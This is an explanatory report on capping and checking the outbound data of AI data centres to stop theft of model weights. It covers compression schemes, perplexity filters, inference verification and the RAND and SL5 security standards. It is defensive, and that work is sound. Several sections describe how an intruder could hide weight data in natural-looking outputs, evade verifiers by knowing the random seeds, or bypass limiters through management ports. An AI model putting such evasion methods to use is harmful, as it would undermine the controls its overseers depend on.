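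On the AIME problems, the original solutions compressed to 0.073 of their uncompressed size and the rewrites to 0.039. Keeping the smallest of ten rewrites gave 0.034, or about 0.5 bits per token of the original. That further 13 percent reduction is small for ten times as much rewriting. Picking the most compressible of ten ordinary solutions, without asking for brevity, only gave 0.063.

Rewriting mostly removes text that was already easy to predict, such as "Step 1" and "Therefore". In an example with Haiku, Anthropic's small model, a solution shrank from about 2,100 characters to 590. Each remaining character took nearly twice as many bits to encode, but the total number of bits still fell by about half.

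Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy on the AIME by only a few percentage points. The researchers also hid the final answer before the rewrite and checked that the model could recover it from the short version. A model may recover the answer from an explanation that is too terse for a human reader to follow, and the tests did not measure clarity or teaching value.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

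The third method sends yes-or-no answers instead of text. Haiku attempts a problem and writes ten questions about its attempt, such as whether it applied a tax to the right items. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. A second copy of Haiku next to Opus can generate the same questions from the same prompt, so only Opus's ten answers have to cross the boundary, at one bit each. A full Opus solution to an AIME problem averages 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits on the paper's measure, so ten bits is a compression factor of 1,800.

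The paper reports that this recovered 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. The gap is the set of problems that Haiku got wrong at first and Opus got right. The 72 percent comes from just 12 problems in number theory. The next highest figure, 40 percent, comes from 15 multiple-choice questions, where two bits would have been enough to send the answer itself.

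Haiku might also improve simply because the questions make it check its work. To measure this, the researchers ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, so that nothing came from Opus. They also had Opus both write and answer the questions.

| Test | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% | 28% |
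| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 29% | 28% | 31% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28% | 37% | 37% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 67% | 72% | 64% |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA) | 15 | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36% | 38% | 52% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7% | 8% | 13% |

Across the 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 107 on its own and about 118 with Opus's answers. The ten bits from Opus added roughly 11 problems, or two percentage points. Almost all the improvement came from Haiku's second look at its own work, which needs no egress. Some of the improvement may be luck, since Haiku often gets a different result on a second attempt. When it retried AIME problems it had solved before, it failed 59 percent of them.

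The transcripts are consistent with this. In 31 percent of the recovered problems, Opus answered yes to every question and corrected nothing. In another 37 percent, most answers were yes but one or two exposed a mistake, which is how the method should work. When the method failed, Haiku had often asked about the wrong things. On programming tasks, it tended to ask about optional extras such as type hints and miss the bug.

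Having Opus write the questions raised the total to about 141 problems. This isn't usable as it stands because a machine outside the boundary could not reproduce Opus's questions without a copy of Opus. The result does suggest that a small model would benefit more if it were trained to ask better questions. Asking 100 questions instead of ten made little consistent difference.

Opus may also have had help that it would lack in service. According to the paper's main text, Opus saw the reference answers while answering the questions, but according to an appendix, the main results used Opus's own solutions. In a separate comparison, average recovery across the eight tests with reference answers was 26.6 percent when Opus answered and 23.9 percent when Haiku did. Without reference answers, the figures were 22.0 and 21.9 percent. The runs without them also let a judge stop the questions early,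 so the missing answers may not explain the whole drop.

### A strong model behind a weaker one

Rinberg and colleagues propose arranging models in layers, with a tighter cap around each more capable model. The strongest model would send out only yes-or-no answers. A weaker model in the next layer, which they call a gateway, would use those answers to write the full text for the customer. A thief who broke into the gateway's machines could steal the gateway model fairly quickly, but could copy the strongest model only through its yes-or-no answers, which carry very little data.

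The design assumes that more capable models are more dangerous if stolen. If the gateway is also too dangerous to lose, it needs a tight cap too, and the layers help little. The more immediate problem is quality: judging by these tests, customers would get little more than Haiku checking its own work.

A developer could fall back on the other methods when the questions fail. The machines inside the boundary can also run the gateway model, so they can compute what it would write. If the result is not good enough, they can send a short rewrite, or an exact compressed copy if the rewrite loses too much. The average saving then depends on how often the methods that send less data work.

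The table below applies each method to the output estimated earlier for OpenAI's APIs in March 2026, about 2.2 trillion tokens a day. It assumes a cap of twice the average traffic, a thief who uses all of it, and answers of 500 tokens. The figure for rewriting comes from maths problems and might not hold for other requests.

| What crosses the boundary | Bits per original token | Output per day | Time to copy 5 TB | Time if the thief compresses 7 times |
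|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 8,640 GB | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| Text compressed with gzip | 6.6 | 1,780 GB | 1.4 days | 5 hours |
| Arithmetic coding, no adapter | 2.7 | 730 GB | 3.4 days | 12 hours |
| Arithmetic coding with adapters | 1.4 | 380 GB | 6.6 days | 23 hours |
| Short rewrites | 0.5 | 135 GB | 19 days | 2.6 days |
| Ten bits per answer | 0.02 | 5.4 GB | 463 days | 66 days |

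Exact compression more than offsets the thief's own compression, since the theft takes 23 hours when both sides compress and seven when neither does. But 23 hours is still far short of the 122 days that would match the median espionage case. The result in the last row also requires the developer to bundle many answers into each message, as Greenblatt suggested, because the addressing data would otherwise be many times larger than the ten bits.

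Compression can also help a thief hide stolen weights. Well-compressed weights look like random bits, and a decoder that receives random bits turns them into text that reads as if the small model had written it. A thief with inside access could send pieces of the weights in place of compressed answers to an accomplice posing as a customer. Someone who glanced at the decoded text might notice nothing wrong, but the accomplice could turn it back into the original bits with a copy of the same small model. The cap would still limit the total amount of data the thief could send.

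### When two machines compute different probabilities

Arithmetic coding works only if both copies of the small model produce the same probabilities. AI chips often give very slightly different results depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. If a number lies near the edge of a stretch, a tiny difference can make the receiver pick the wrong token. The receiver's model then predicts the next token from the wrong text, and the rest of the message decodes to nonsense. *Meet LLMc* (2025), from the University of Washington's SyFI Lab, describes the same obstacle, which delayed the lab's compressor until the company Thinking Machines published a way to make models give repeatable results.

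A developer that controls both ends can install matching chips and software. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest restarting the code about every 64 tokens, which they estimate adds 0.125 bits per token. The restarts keep small numerical errors from building up, but the published procedure still predicts from all the earlier text. One wrong token could therefore still corrupt the blocks after it, and they acknowledge that the method needs more work.

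Another remedy, PMATIC, adds helper bits that bring the two sides back into agreement. On 90 question-and-answer transcripts, it used 0.75 bits per token, while perfect coding would have used 0.45. The yes-or-no method can avoid the problem more simply because incoming data is uncapped. The outside copy of Haiku can send its questions in through a one-way link, so the two copies no longer have to agree.

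### The computing cost

The small model has to process every token twice, once on each side of the boundary. A seven-billion-parameter predictor does about 7 percent as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the two passes add roughly 13 percent. Encoding is quick because the sender already has the whole answer, but decoding is slower because the receiver must recover each token before the model can predict the next.

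Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, at two German universities, are more sceptical about the cost. In *Waiting to Decompress*, they complain of "painfully low inference speed" and note that recent papers on this kind of compression leave out running time. They ask when it makes economic sense for data in general. A developer under a cap has more reason to pay for it, because each byte saved lets the developer lower the cap, but it would still need many chips outside the boundary just to decompress text.

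### Research code and other exact work

Rewriting and yes-or-no questions are a poor fit for long programs. One wrong character can stop a program from running or, worse, change an experiment's result without any visible error. The programming test used short functions, with Opus answers averaging 164 tokens, so it is weak evidence about projects with thousands of interdependent lines. On problems Haiku had already solved, the question protocol changed as many as 11 percent of correct answers to wrong ones. That figure excludes the two hardest tests, where Haiku's results were unstable. Nobody has tested the protocol on open-ended work such as code review, where there is no single right answer.

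That leaves exact compression. In the LMSYS conversations, code was the hardest topic to compress without an adapter, at 4.2 bits per token. The code adapter reduced this to about 1.5 bits, while adapters for other topics averaged 3.0. A developer would therefore want to train the predictor on its own code.

OpenAI has published a useful check on this figure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats training a language model as equivalent to training a compressor, and released the prediction losses of OpenAI's models. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI measured these losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so dividing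 it by 0.693 gives bits per token.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. These convert to 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits. The comparison between models is rough. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the test set is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

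A developer could not use its newest model as the predictor, because the receiver would need a copy of the weights outside the boundary. By OpenAI's figures, code compressed with GPT-4 would take up only about 19 percent more space than code compressed with the recent model, so an old model, or one that anyone can download, may be good enough.

Exact compression of code therefore seems likely to take between 1.1 and 1.5 bits per token. A million tokens of code would shrink from 4 MB of plain text to between 140 and 190 KB. The sender should add a checksum, a short number computed from the file, so that the receiver can detect a decoding failure and request the file again. A 256-bit checksum on a file of 10,000 tokens adds less than 0.03 bits per token. Agents also write progress reports and explanations for the people supervising them. The developer could send short rewrites of these, provided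 the exact logs stay inside the boundary for anyone who needs to check a detail.

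## The inference verification study: checking outputs for hidden data

In Brown and colleagues' threat model, a thief hides weight data inside ordinary-looking answers. The cap has to let those answers through, so the volume of outbound data doesn't reveal the theft. To slow this kind of theft, a developer has to check the answers for hidden data.

### Flagging improbable text

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed passing all outgoing text through a small language model and blocking or flagging text that is improbable under that model. Natural text has low perplexity, while raw weight data written out as characters has very high perplexity. A small model costs little to run, and it can check text afterwards so that users don't have to wait. The filter can also tolerate many false positives. If it wrongly flagged 100 MB of text a day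 and the developer let that much flagged text out anyway, a thief using that allowance would need 20,000 days to take 2 TB, Karvonen's figure for GPT-4's weights.

That calculation leaves out data hidden in text that passes the filter. Greenblatt objected in the comments that an intruder with full control of the data centre can make hidden data read like natural language. Low perplexity shows only that the text is compressible, so the developer might as well compress it and lower the cap. Greenblatt preferred compression partly because a limit on the number of bits is easier to enforce securely than a judgement about text. Compression could also take account of how the large model picks its words and send only what the small model failed to predict about the large one's probabilities, whereas a filter has to tolerate all the ordinary variety in the large model's writing.

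Karvonen replied that a developer can use both, as long as the filter runs before the compression makes the data look random. Karvonen thought the filter would work best against an intruder who controls only some of the machines. Karvonen also expected that making hidden data look natural would reduce how much fits, but had no numbers for this. Greenblatt's objection seems right for an intruder who controls all the machines, but the filter is still an easy way to catch a careless intruder.

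### Recomputing the answer

Inference verification is a much narrower test than a perplexity filter. It checks whether a specific model, given a specific prompt and random numbers, would have written exactly the tokens in the output. The inference verification study, released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, worked out how much such a check could slow a weight thief. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested the same scoring method as a way to find faults in AI services.

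At each step a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server's software picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed. If the developer records the prompt, the answer and the seed, a second machine can repeat the calculation and find the token the server should have picked. A server that follows this procedure has very little freedom over which tokens it outputs. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates.

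In the proposed system, the server that passes answers to customers logs every exchange. An isolated verification server recomputes a random sample with a trusted copy of the model, and security staff investigate large discrepancies.

### Why honest machines disagree

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For a machine that keeps four digits, 1,000 plus 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. AI chips add long lists of numbers in varying orders, which causes the same small differences that can garble arithmetic coding. Here they rarely change which token the model picks, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can also change which experts process a token, which may make the differences larger.

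*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured how often this happens on honest servers, using 250 answers from each of four open models.

| Model | Design | Tokens that differ | Answers with at least one difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% |
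| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% |

The two mixture-of-experts models differed three to four times as often as the dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. If the pattern holds, data theft would be harder to detect in large models such as Kimi K3, which use mixtures of experts, because a thief can hide data in honest variation.

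A verifier therefore can't treat every difference as tampering. It measures how far the token that left the server fell short of the one that should have been chosen under the same random numbers. Rounding can easily explain a small gap but not a large one. The verifier converts the gap into a score that estimates how likely honest hardware was to produce that token, and the developer sets the alarm threshold using traffic from machines it trusts. The score rated about 0.1 percent of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B as maximally suspicious, so the study added a second test based on how highly the model had ranked the token before the random numbers were applied.

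### An upper limit on hidden data

The study counts how many different tokens the verifier would accept at each position. A position with one acceptable token can carry no hidden data, one with two can carry at most one bit, and one with four at most two bits. The average of these limits over all positions caps how much hidden data a thief can send per token without being flagged, whatever method the thief uses. The cap holds even if an outside accomplice knows the random numbers and has an exact copy of the model's probabilities, so most real thieves would probably manage less.

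The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model generated up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited a thief to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum capacity while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01 percent of honest tokens. The study describes this as slowing theft by a factor of more than 200, enough to stretch a two-day theft to over a year.

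The maximum is about 17 bits per token, which is what a free choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens could carry. Half a percent of that is 0.085 bits per token. The limit could be lower if the developer also protects the random numbers so that the intruder can't search for convenient ones. In a simplified example where 2 percent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the intruder gets at most 0.02 bits per token.

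These limits come from ordinary prompts. The researchers leave open whether a thief could find prompts that produce many more near-ties, which would raise the capacity. The check became slightly weaker with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens. Coding agents often work with much longer prompts, and Kimi K3 has roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

### What the check does to the time formula

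The check lowers f, the share of the cap that the thief can use. How far f falls depends on how the developer encodes its text. A token takes 32 bits as plain text, so 0.085 hidden bits per token gives an f of about 0.0027. With the arithmetic coding described earlier, a token takes about 1.4 bits, so f is 0.061.

The table applies this to the earlier estimate of about 2.2 trillion output tokens a day for OpenAI's APIs, with 5 TB of weights and a cap of twice the average traffic. The figures are for a thief who fills the spare half of the cap with extra answers that also pass the check.

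| How the text leaves | Cap per day | Time with no check | f with the check | Time with the check | If the thief compresses 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17,280 GB | 7 hours | 0.0027 | 109 days | 16 days |
| Arithmetic coding with adapters | 756 GB | 6.6 days | 0.061 | 109 days | 16 days |

Once outputs are checked, the amount of hidden data depends on the number of tokens that leave, not their size in bytes, so the benefits of compression and checking do not multiply. Compression is still worthwhile because, if the intruder defeats the verifier, the lower cap makes the theft take 6.6 days instead of seven hours.

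The 200-fold slowdown is also measured against a thief who fills every token with weight data, which customers would notice at once. Brown and colleagues assumed in their compression study that at most a tenth of each answer could carry hidden data. Measured against a thief with that limit, the check on plain text gives about a 38-fold slowdown.

A delay of 16 days is far short of the 122 days of the median espionage case. But if the developer's best model produces only a tenth of the total output, the same theft takes 156 days, even with compression. Inference verification is therefore one of the few measures that could protect a heavily used model against a patient thief without cutting service.

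### False alarms

At a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent per token, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token. If the developer checked all 2.2 trillion tokens, it would get some 220 million false flags a day. Staff can't investigate each one, so the developer has to combine the evidence from many answers. The study leaves the method to the developer.

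Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used the study's rule as a simple alarm, triggered by the first token in the rule's worst category. The alarm went off on nearly every honest sequence of 250 answers and completely missed one of their two simulated attacks.

The study's own monitor first records how often honest answers contain differences of various sizes. It then keeps a running measure of evidence, which rises when differences appear more often than that and falls when they don't. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is mathematically guaranteed to stay below 1 percent, however long the monitor runs, provided honest traffic remains like the traffic used to set it up. A software update or a new kind of prompt can break that condition.

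The monitor caught every simulated theft by an intruder who could not see the random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the random numbers was much harder to catch. The results varied by model, and some slow leaks went unnoticed for all 250 answers. A real theft of terabytes would involve many more answers, but checking more of them does not help if the leak stays within the honest rate. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the random numbers away from the servers that run the model.

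### What the recomputation costs

The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this is three to five times as fast as generating them. The verifier saves nothing on the prompt, which it has to process again. If nine tenths of all tokens are in prompts, rechecking everything would take roughly 70 to 80 percent as much computing as serving the original requests.

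Checking a random sample takes much less computing. If 1 percent of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. At OpenAI's estimated volume, with answers of 500 tokens, checking one in 10,000 means checking 432,000 answers a day, so the first 460 would take about a minute and a half. The researchers estimate that one checking chip for every 200,000 chips running the service would be enough. That estimate covers getting altered answers into the sample, but recognising them as altered may take much more checking.

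Checking a sample of outputs can reveal a theft only after some data has left. A developer could instead hold every answer until it passes the check and have the server regenerate any that fail, but the developer would have to pay to recompute every answer, and customers would have to wait.

The developer could also use Thinking Machines' method for repeatable results to remove the normal differences in output. The method works on matching hardware and takes about 60 percent more computing. Any difference would then be evidence of a fault or tampering, and the checked text would have no capacity for hidden data. The developer would still need the logs and the verifier.

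Developers also have everyday reasons to build such a check. Karvonen and colleagues detected a model secretly running at 4-bit precision within 300 tokens, and they point to a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone found it. They did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model by having a small one draft tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. The verifier would need extra records to reproduce those decisions.

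### The verifier and the logs

A thief who controls the verifier can make every answer pass, so the verifier, like the limiter, needs separate machines and administrators. The developer should assume that anyone who can break into the main servers will try the same methods on it. The verifier is easier to defend because it doesn't have to be fast, so it can use simpler code and spend most of its time disconnected from the network. It holds a full copy of the weights, which makes it a target, but it only has to send out verdicts. At one bit for each of 432,000 daily answers, the verdicts total 54 KB a day, so the developer can put an extremely tight cap on its outbound data.

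The logs must show what was actually sent out, and nobody should be able to alter them unnoticed. The random numbers must come from a system that the intruder can't influence. The intruder also must not know which answers the verifier will check, or they could hide data in the others.

All outgoing data also has to pass through the checked channel, with every answer matched to an incoming request. The study assumes that no information escapes through the timing of messages. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe equipment that would help with both. Taps on every cable record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves, so that an inspector can later demand the original data and check it. The fingerprints can't reveal information carried by the timing or addressing data of messages, so a separate gateway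 device removes that information. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They designed the equipment for checking compliance with international AI agreements, but a developer guarding its weights needs much the same thing.

### Files, logs and tool outputs

The check works only on tokens that a model wrote. Files, server logs and the output of programs that an agent runs come from other software, so recomputing the model's answer can't verify them. The developer could rerun the program that produced a file, but would need a record of its inputs and a trusted copy of the program. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) applies this more general idea to AI agreements: the better an approved computation on known inputs predicts the output, the less hidden data the output can contain.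 Rerunning a researcher's one-off experiment could take as much compute as the original.

Unchecked data can cancel most of the benefit of checking outputs. Suppose a developer caps outbound data at 100 GB a day, with half reserved for checked text and half for unchecked files. A thief could hide at most 0.13 GB a day in the text but could send 50 GB a day as files, which adds up to 5 TB after 100 days. The developer needs a separate, much lower cap for anything the verifier can't recompute, and has to stop people from sending files through the text channel.

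## RAND's security levels and the draft Security Level 5 standard

None of the compression and verification studies recommends a particular cap. Most of the published figures come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 specialists from governments, AI companies and the security industry. In March 2026, the Security Level 5 Task Force, a cross-industry group, published a draft standard that turns RAND's strictest level into detailed requirements. The draft relies on a hardware cap to keep the weights in if every other defence fails, but does not specify how low the cap should be.

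### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND sorts attacks into classes by the people, time and money behind them. Each security level describes the protection that would probably stop the matching class.

| Level | Attackers | People and time | Budget | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
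| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | A few central copies, restricted ways to use the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 people, one year | $10 million | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
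| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Complete isolation of the weights, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. A layer counts as independent only if it should hold when all the others have failed. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks for security teams, not as a certification standard. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states.

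They also had a "heated debate" about limits on output. Some called the limits incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to it. Judging by the token volumes published since, a tight cap suits a model that sends out little text but not a popular public service.

### RAND's figures for outbound data

SL1 and SL2 set no limit on outbound data. But SL2 requires the company to track copies of the weights across its network, and a cap is of little use without that tracking.

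At SL3, RAND wants every way of using the weights to have some protection against copying, and suggests three:

- a reviewed interface that returns only the model's output;
- an environment where approved researchers can run any code they like, but with a limit on the total output;
- an isolated computer or network that nobody can connect to from outside or carry storage devices into or out of.

For the second option, RAND gives several example limits: less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, 400 KB an hour, or 1 GB a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 researchers. These limits allow very different amounts. For a 5 TB model, 1 percent is 50 GB a year, but 50 researchers using their full quotas could take out 600 GB a year. RAND also equates 400 KB an hour with about 100 bits per second, when it is about 100 bytes, or nearly 900 bits. An engineer who confused the units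 could set a real cap eight times too high.

SL3 also limits how fast each login can query the model. RAND estimates that even at 100 tokens per second, a theft would probably take months. At that rate and four bytes per token, extracting 5 TB through one login would take about 400 years, so a thief would need roughly a thousand logins to finish in five months.

At SL4 the limit applies to every network connection between the protected machines and the outside, and hardware has to enforce it. RAND's example is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, though it says that setting the right figure needs more research. For a 5 TB model, that is 685 MB a day, about the speed of a dial-up modem. A protected area can be a whole data centre or a single device, and each area has its own limit. A developer could therefore serve more customers by running many small protected areas, each sending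 up to about 2,000 tokens of plain text per second. But a thief who controlled 100 of them could collect all the weights in 73 days.

SL5 allows two ways to hold the weights. The first is a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 GB a month may leave by any route, including discs and paper. Several people must approve each transfer, and each storage device may have room for at most 1% of the weights, which for a 5 TB model is 50 GB, the capacity of a dual-layer Blu-ray disc. The second is a sealed hardware module that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. RAND expected developers to use such modules for all models in service, but knew of none that existed.

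The table applies these figures to a 5 TB model. The last column assumes the thief compresses the weights by a factor of 7.

| RAND's example | Level | Cap per day | Time to take the file | Time with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | SL3 | 9.6 MB | 1,400 years | 200 years |
| 1 percent a year | SL3 | 137 MB | 100 years | 14 years |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 researchers | SL3 | 1.6 GB | 8.3 years | 14 months |
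| 5 percent a year | SL4 | 685 MB | 20 years | 2.9 years |
| 50 GB a month | SL5 | 1.6 GB | 8.3 years | 14 months |

All of these are much lower than 13 GB a day, the cap at which stealing the uncompressed weights would take as long as the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. For a model of this size, the SL5 limit of 50 GB a month is looser than the SL4 limit. The SL4 limit still applies to network connections at SL5, so the higher allowance mainly leaves extra room for discs and other media. For models larger than 12 TB, the SL5 limit is stricter.

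RAND advises developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief who copies just four bits of each weight can still get a good model. RAND also raises the possibility that part of a mixture-of-experts model, perhaps a quarter, could be dangerous by itself. With the tenfold reduction, the SL4 cap for a 5 TB model falls to 68 MB a day. RAND warns that limiting output may stop working as a defence if much smaller models become dangerous.

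### An air-gapped network with weight enclaves inside it

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe a developer approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case. They expect the value of such a developer's best models to come increasingly from research inside the company and less from serving customers. This makes a cap on outbound data more practical because the developer no longer has to send text to millions of people, although automated AI researchers also write a great deal.

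The draft is version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. It adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The design places smaller zones inside an outer network, the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The SL5 Network can span several data centres and offices joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose it. Staff can use the network only from rooms that follow American rules for handling secret intelligence, with radio shielding, no wireless devices and double-door entrances. Incoming data waits in a separate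 staging area until the company screens it for anything designed to attack its systems or models.

The weights stay in weight enclaves inside this network. Any work that needs direct access to them happens there, including training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. Enclave machines run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively, so someone studying a model's internals has to get each new script approved before trying it.

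When a model inside the enclave runs an experiment, it writes the code and sends it out to a confined machine in the wider SL5 Network. This lets the company run experimental code without full human review while keeping it away from the weights. Everything the model sends out for the experiment counts against the cap, but the results can return freely because the cap applies only to data leaving the enclave.

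Greenblatt's intermediate data centre does almost the opposite of this, with a fast link from the weights and the tight cap further out. In the Task Force's design, a thief would have to get the file through the slow inner boundary and then across the air gap. The drawback is that the cap restricts traffic between a model and its own experiments, which Greenblatt's arrangement leaves almost unrestricted.

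The air gap is still necessary because the draft also protects research secrets, which are far too small for a cap to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some can leak in a brief conversation.

### Moving weights on physical media

Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. If a developer needs to move more data than the cap allows, for example to send a finished model to another site, staff have to carry it on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could rule out training one model across several sites, which normally requires constant heavy traffic between them.

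The safety of such a disk depends on encryption, guards and the people who hold the keys. Encryption makes the disk useless to a thief who doesn't have the keys. The draft requires two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them with its highest clearance, and suggests splitting keys so that nobody can use them alone.

RAND's SL5 benchmark is stricter than the Task Force's rule. Ordinary media leaving the isolated network can hold at most 1% of the weights, and a complete copy can leave only inside a sealed module that will not output it. The Task Force's rule is easier to follow with existing equipment, but it creates a routine procedure for carrying the whole file out of the enclave, which a state that can recruit or coerce staff would have good reason to target.

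### A limit that holds even if nobody notices the theft

The draft's rule on exfiltration requires hardware to limit the data leaving each enclave, so that a thief cannot take the weights within an acceptable time "even if attempts go undetected". Anthropic's stated aim for its own egress limits is more modest. It expects them to slow a thief until its staff detect the theft.

A cap that doesn't rely on detecting the theft must be low enough that stealing the weights takes longer than they stay valuable. If a 5 TB model stays valuable for two years and the thief can compress it by a factor of 7, the cap must be just under 1 GB a day. If the model stays valuable for five years, the cap must be about 390 MB a day.

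The rule assumes, as the draft states, that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the developer needs other controls. In this example, the model's total output over the two years has to be smaller than the compressed file, which is about 714 GB. A cap of 1 GB a day allows 250 million tokens of plain text daily, or about 5.7 billion if they are compressed to 1.4 bits each.

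Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to make do with less:

- put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave;
- remove reasoning tokens before sending an answer out;
- combine many results into a summary, or extract only the information that someone needs;
- send out a high-level plan for an experiment and have a less capable model in the wider network carry it out.

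The last of these could reduce outbound data the most. Sending the million tokens an agent might write during an experiment would take 4 MB, while sending a 1,000-token plan would take 4 KB. But the weaker model then does most of the work, and its mistakes could offset the savings through lost time or repeated requests for help. The idea resembles the layered design of Rinberg and colleagues, in which ten yes-or-no answers from a strong model gave a weaker one little help. A written plan carries far more information, so it may well help more, but the draft includes no test results.

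### How hardware enforces the limit

The simplest limiter is a slow physical link. RAND suggests cables with limited bandwidth, but ordinary network equipment is far too fast. Even old 10-megabit Ethernet can carry 108 GB a day. A serial line, which engineers use to configure equipment, carries about 1 GB a day at 115,200 bits per second. Software normally sets a serial port's speed, so the developer would need a separate converter with a clock fixed at that rate.

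A slow link delays every transfer, even when hardly anyone has used the day's allowance. A 10 MB file would take more than 14 minutes to cross this link. A simple device that counts bytes can handle bursts better. Its allowance grows at a fixed rate, timed by its own clock, up to a set maximum. When a message arrives, the device compares the message's length, including the addressing data, with the remaining allowance. If there is enough, it subtracts the length and lets the message through. Otherwise it blocks the message.

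At SL4, RAND wants all outside connections to pass through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. One option is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure. An intruder who reached its configuration port could change the limit on outbound data, so the developer has to lock or remove the port. The other option is an ASIC, a chip built for one task. Nobody can reprogram its circuits, but the developer may have to replace the chip to change the limit.

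Data can still enter at full speed through a data diode, a one-way connection. A typical design uses an optical fibre with a light source at the outer end and only a light sensor at the inner end, so no data can travel back. The developer can then send prompts and experimental results into the enclave without opening a fast route out.

A software rule is weaker than a link with a fixed clock because an intruder with administrator rights can change the rule remotely, copy the weights and then restore the old setting. To speed up the link, someone has to physically alter the equipment. The draft requires at least two cleared people to be present in the secure areas at all times, so an outsider would have to get past them or recruit them.

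The draft does not apply its two-supplier rule for encryption devices to the limiter. A developer could still follow that rule by putting two limiters from different makers in series, so that either would enforce the cap if the other failed open.

### Maintenance, misconfiguration and unlisted connections

Repairs are a common source of routes around the limiter. Many servers contain a small management computer with its own network port, so engineers can fix a machine that will not start. If a technician connects that port to an ordinary office network over a one-gigabit line, a thief who controls the server may be able to send out 5 TB in 11 hours. Failed drives are another risk if staff return them to the supplier without destroying the data.

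RAND's SL5 rules forbid connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to fix a critical service that is down. This is hard to follow during an outage, when the company is losing money every hour. The draft standard's ban on outside connections will be hard to follow for the same reason. Attackers can also cross an air gap through suppliers. RAND cites a report that the Stuxnet worm entered Iran's nuclear facilities through hacked suppliers.

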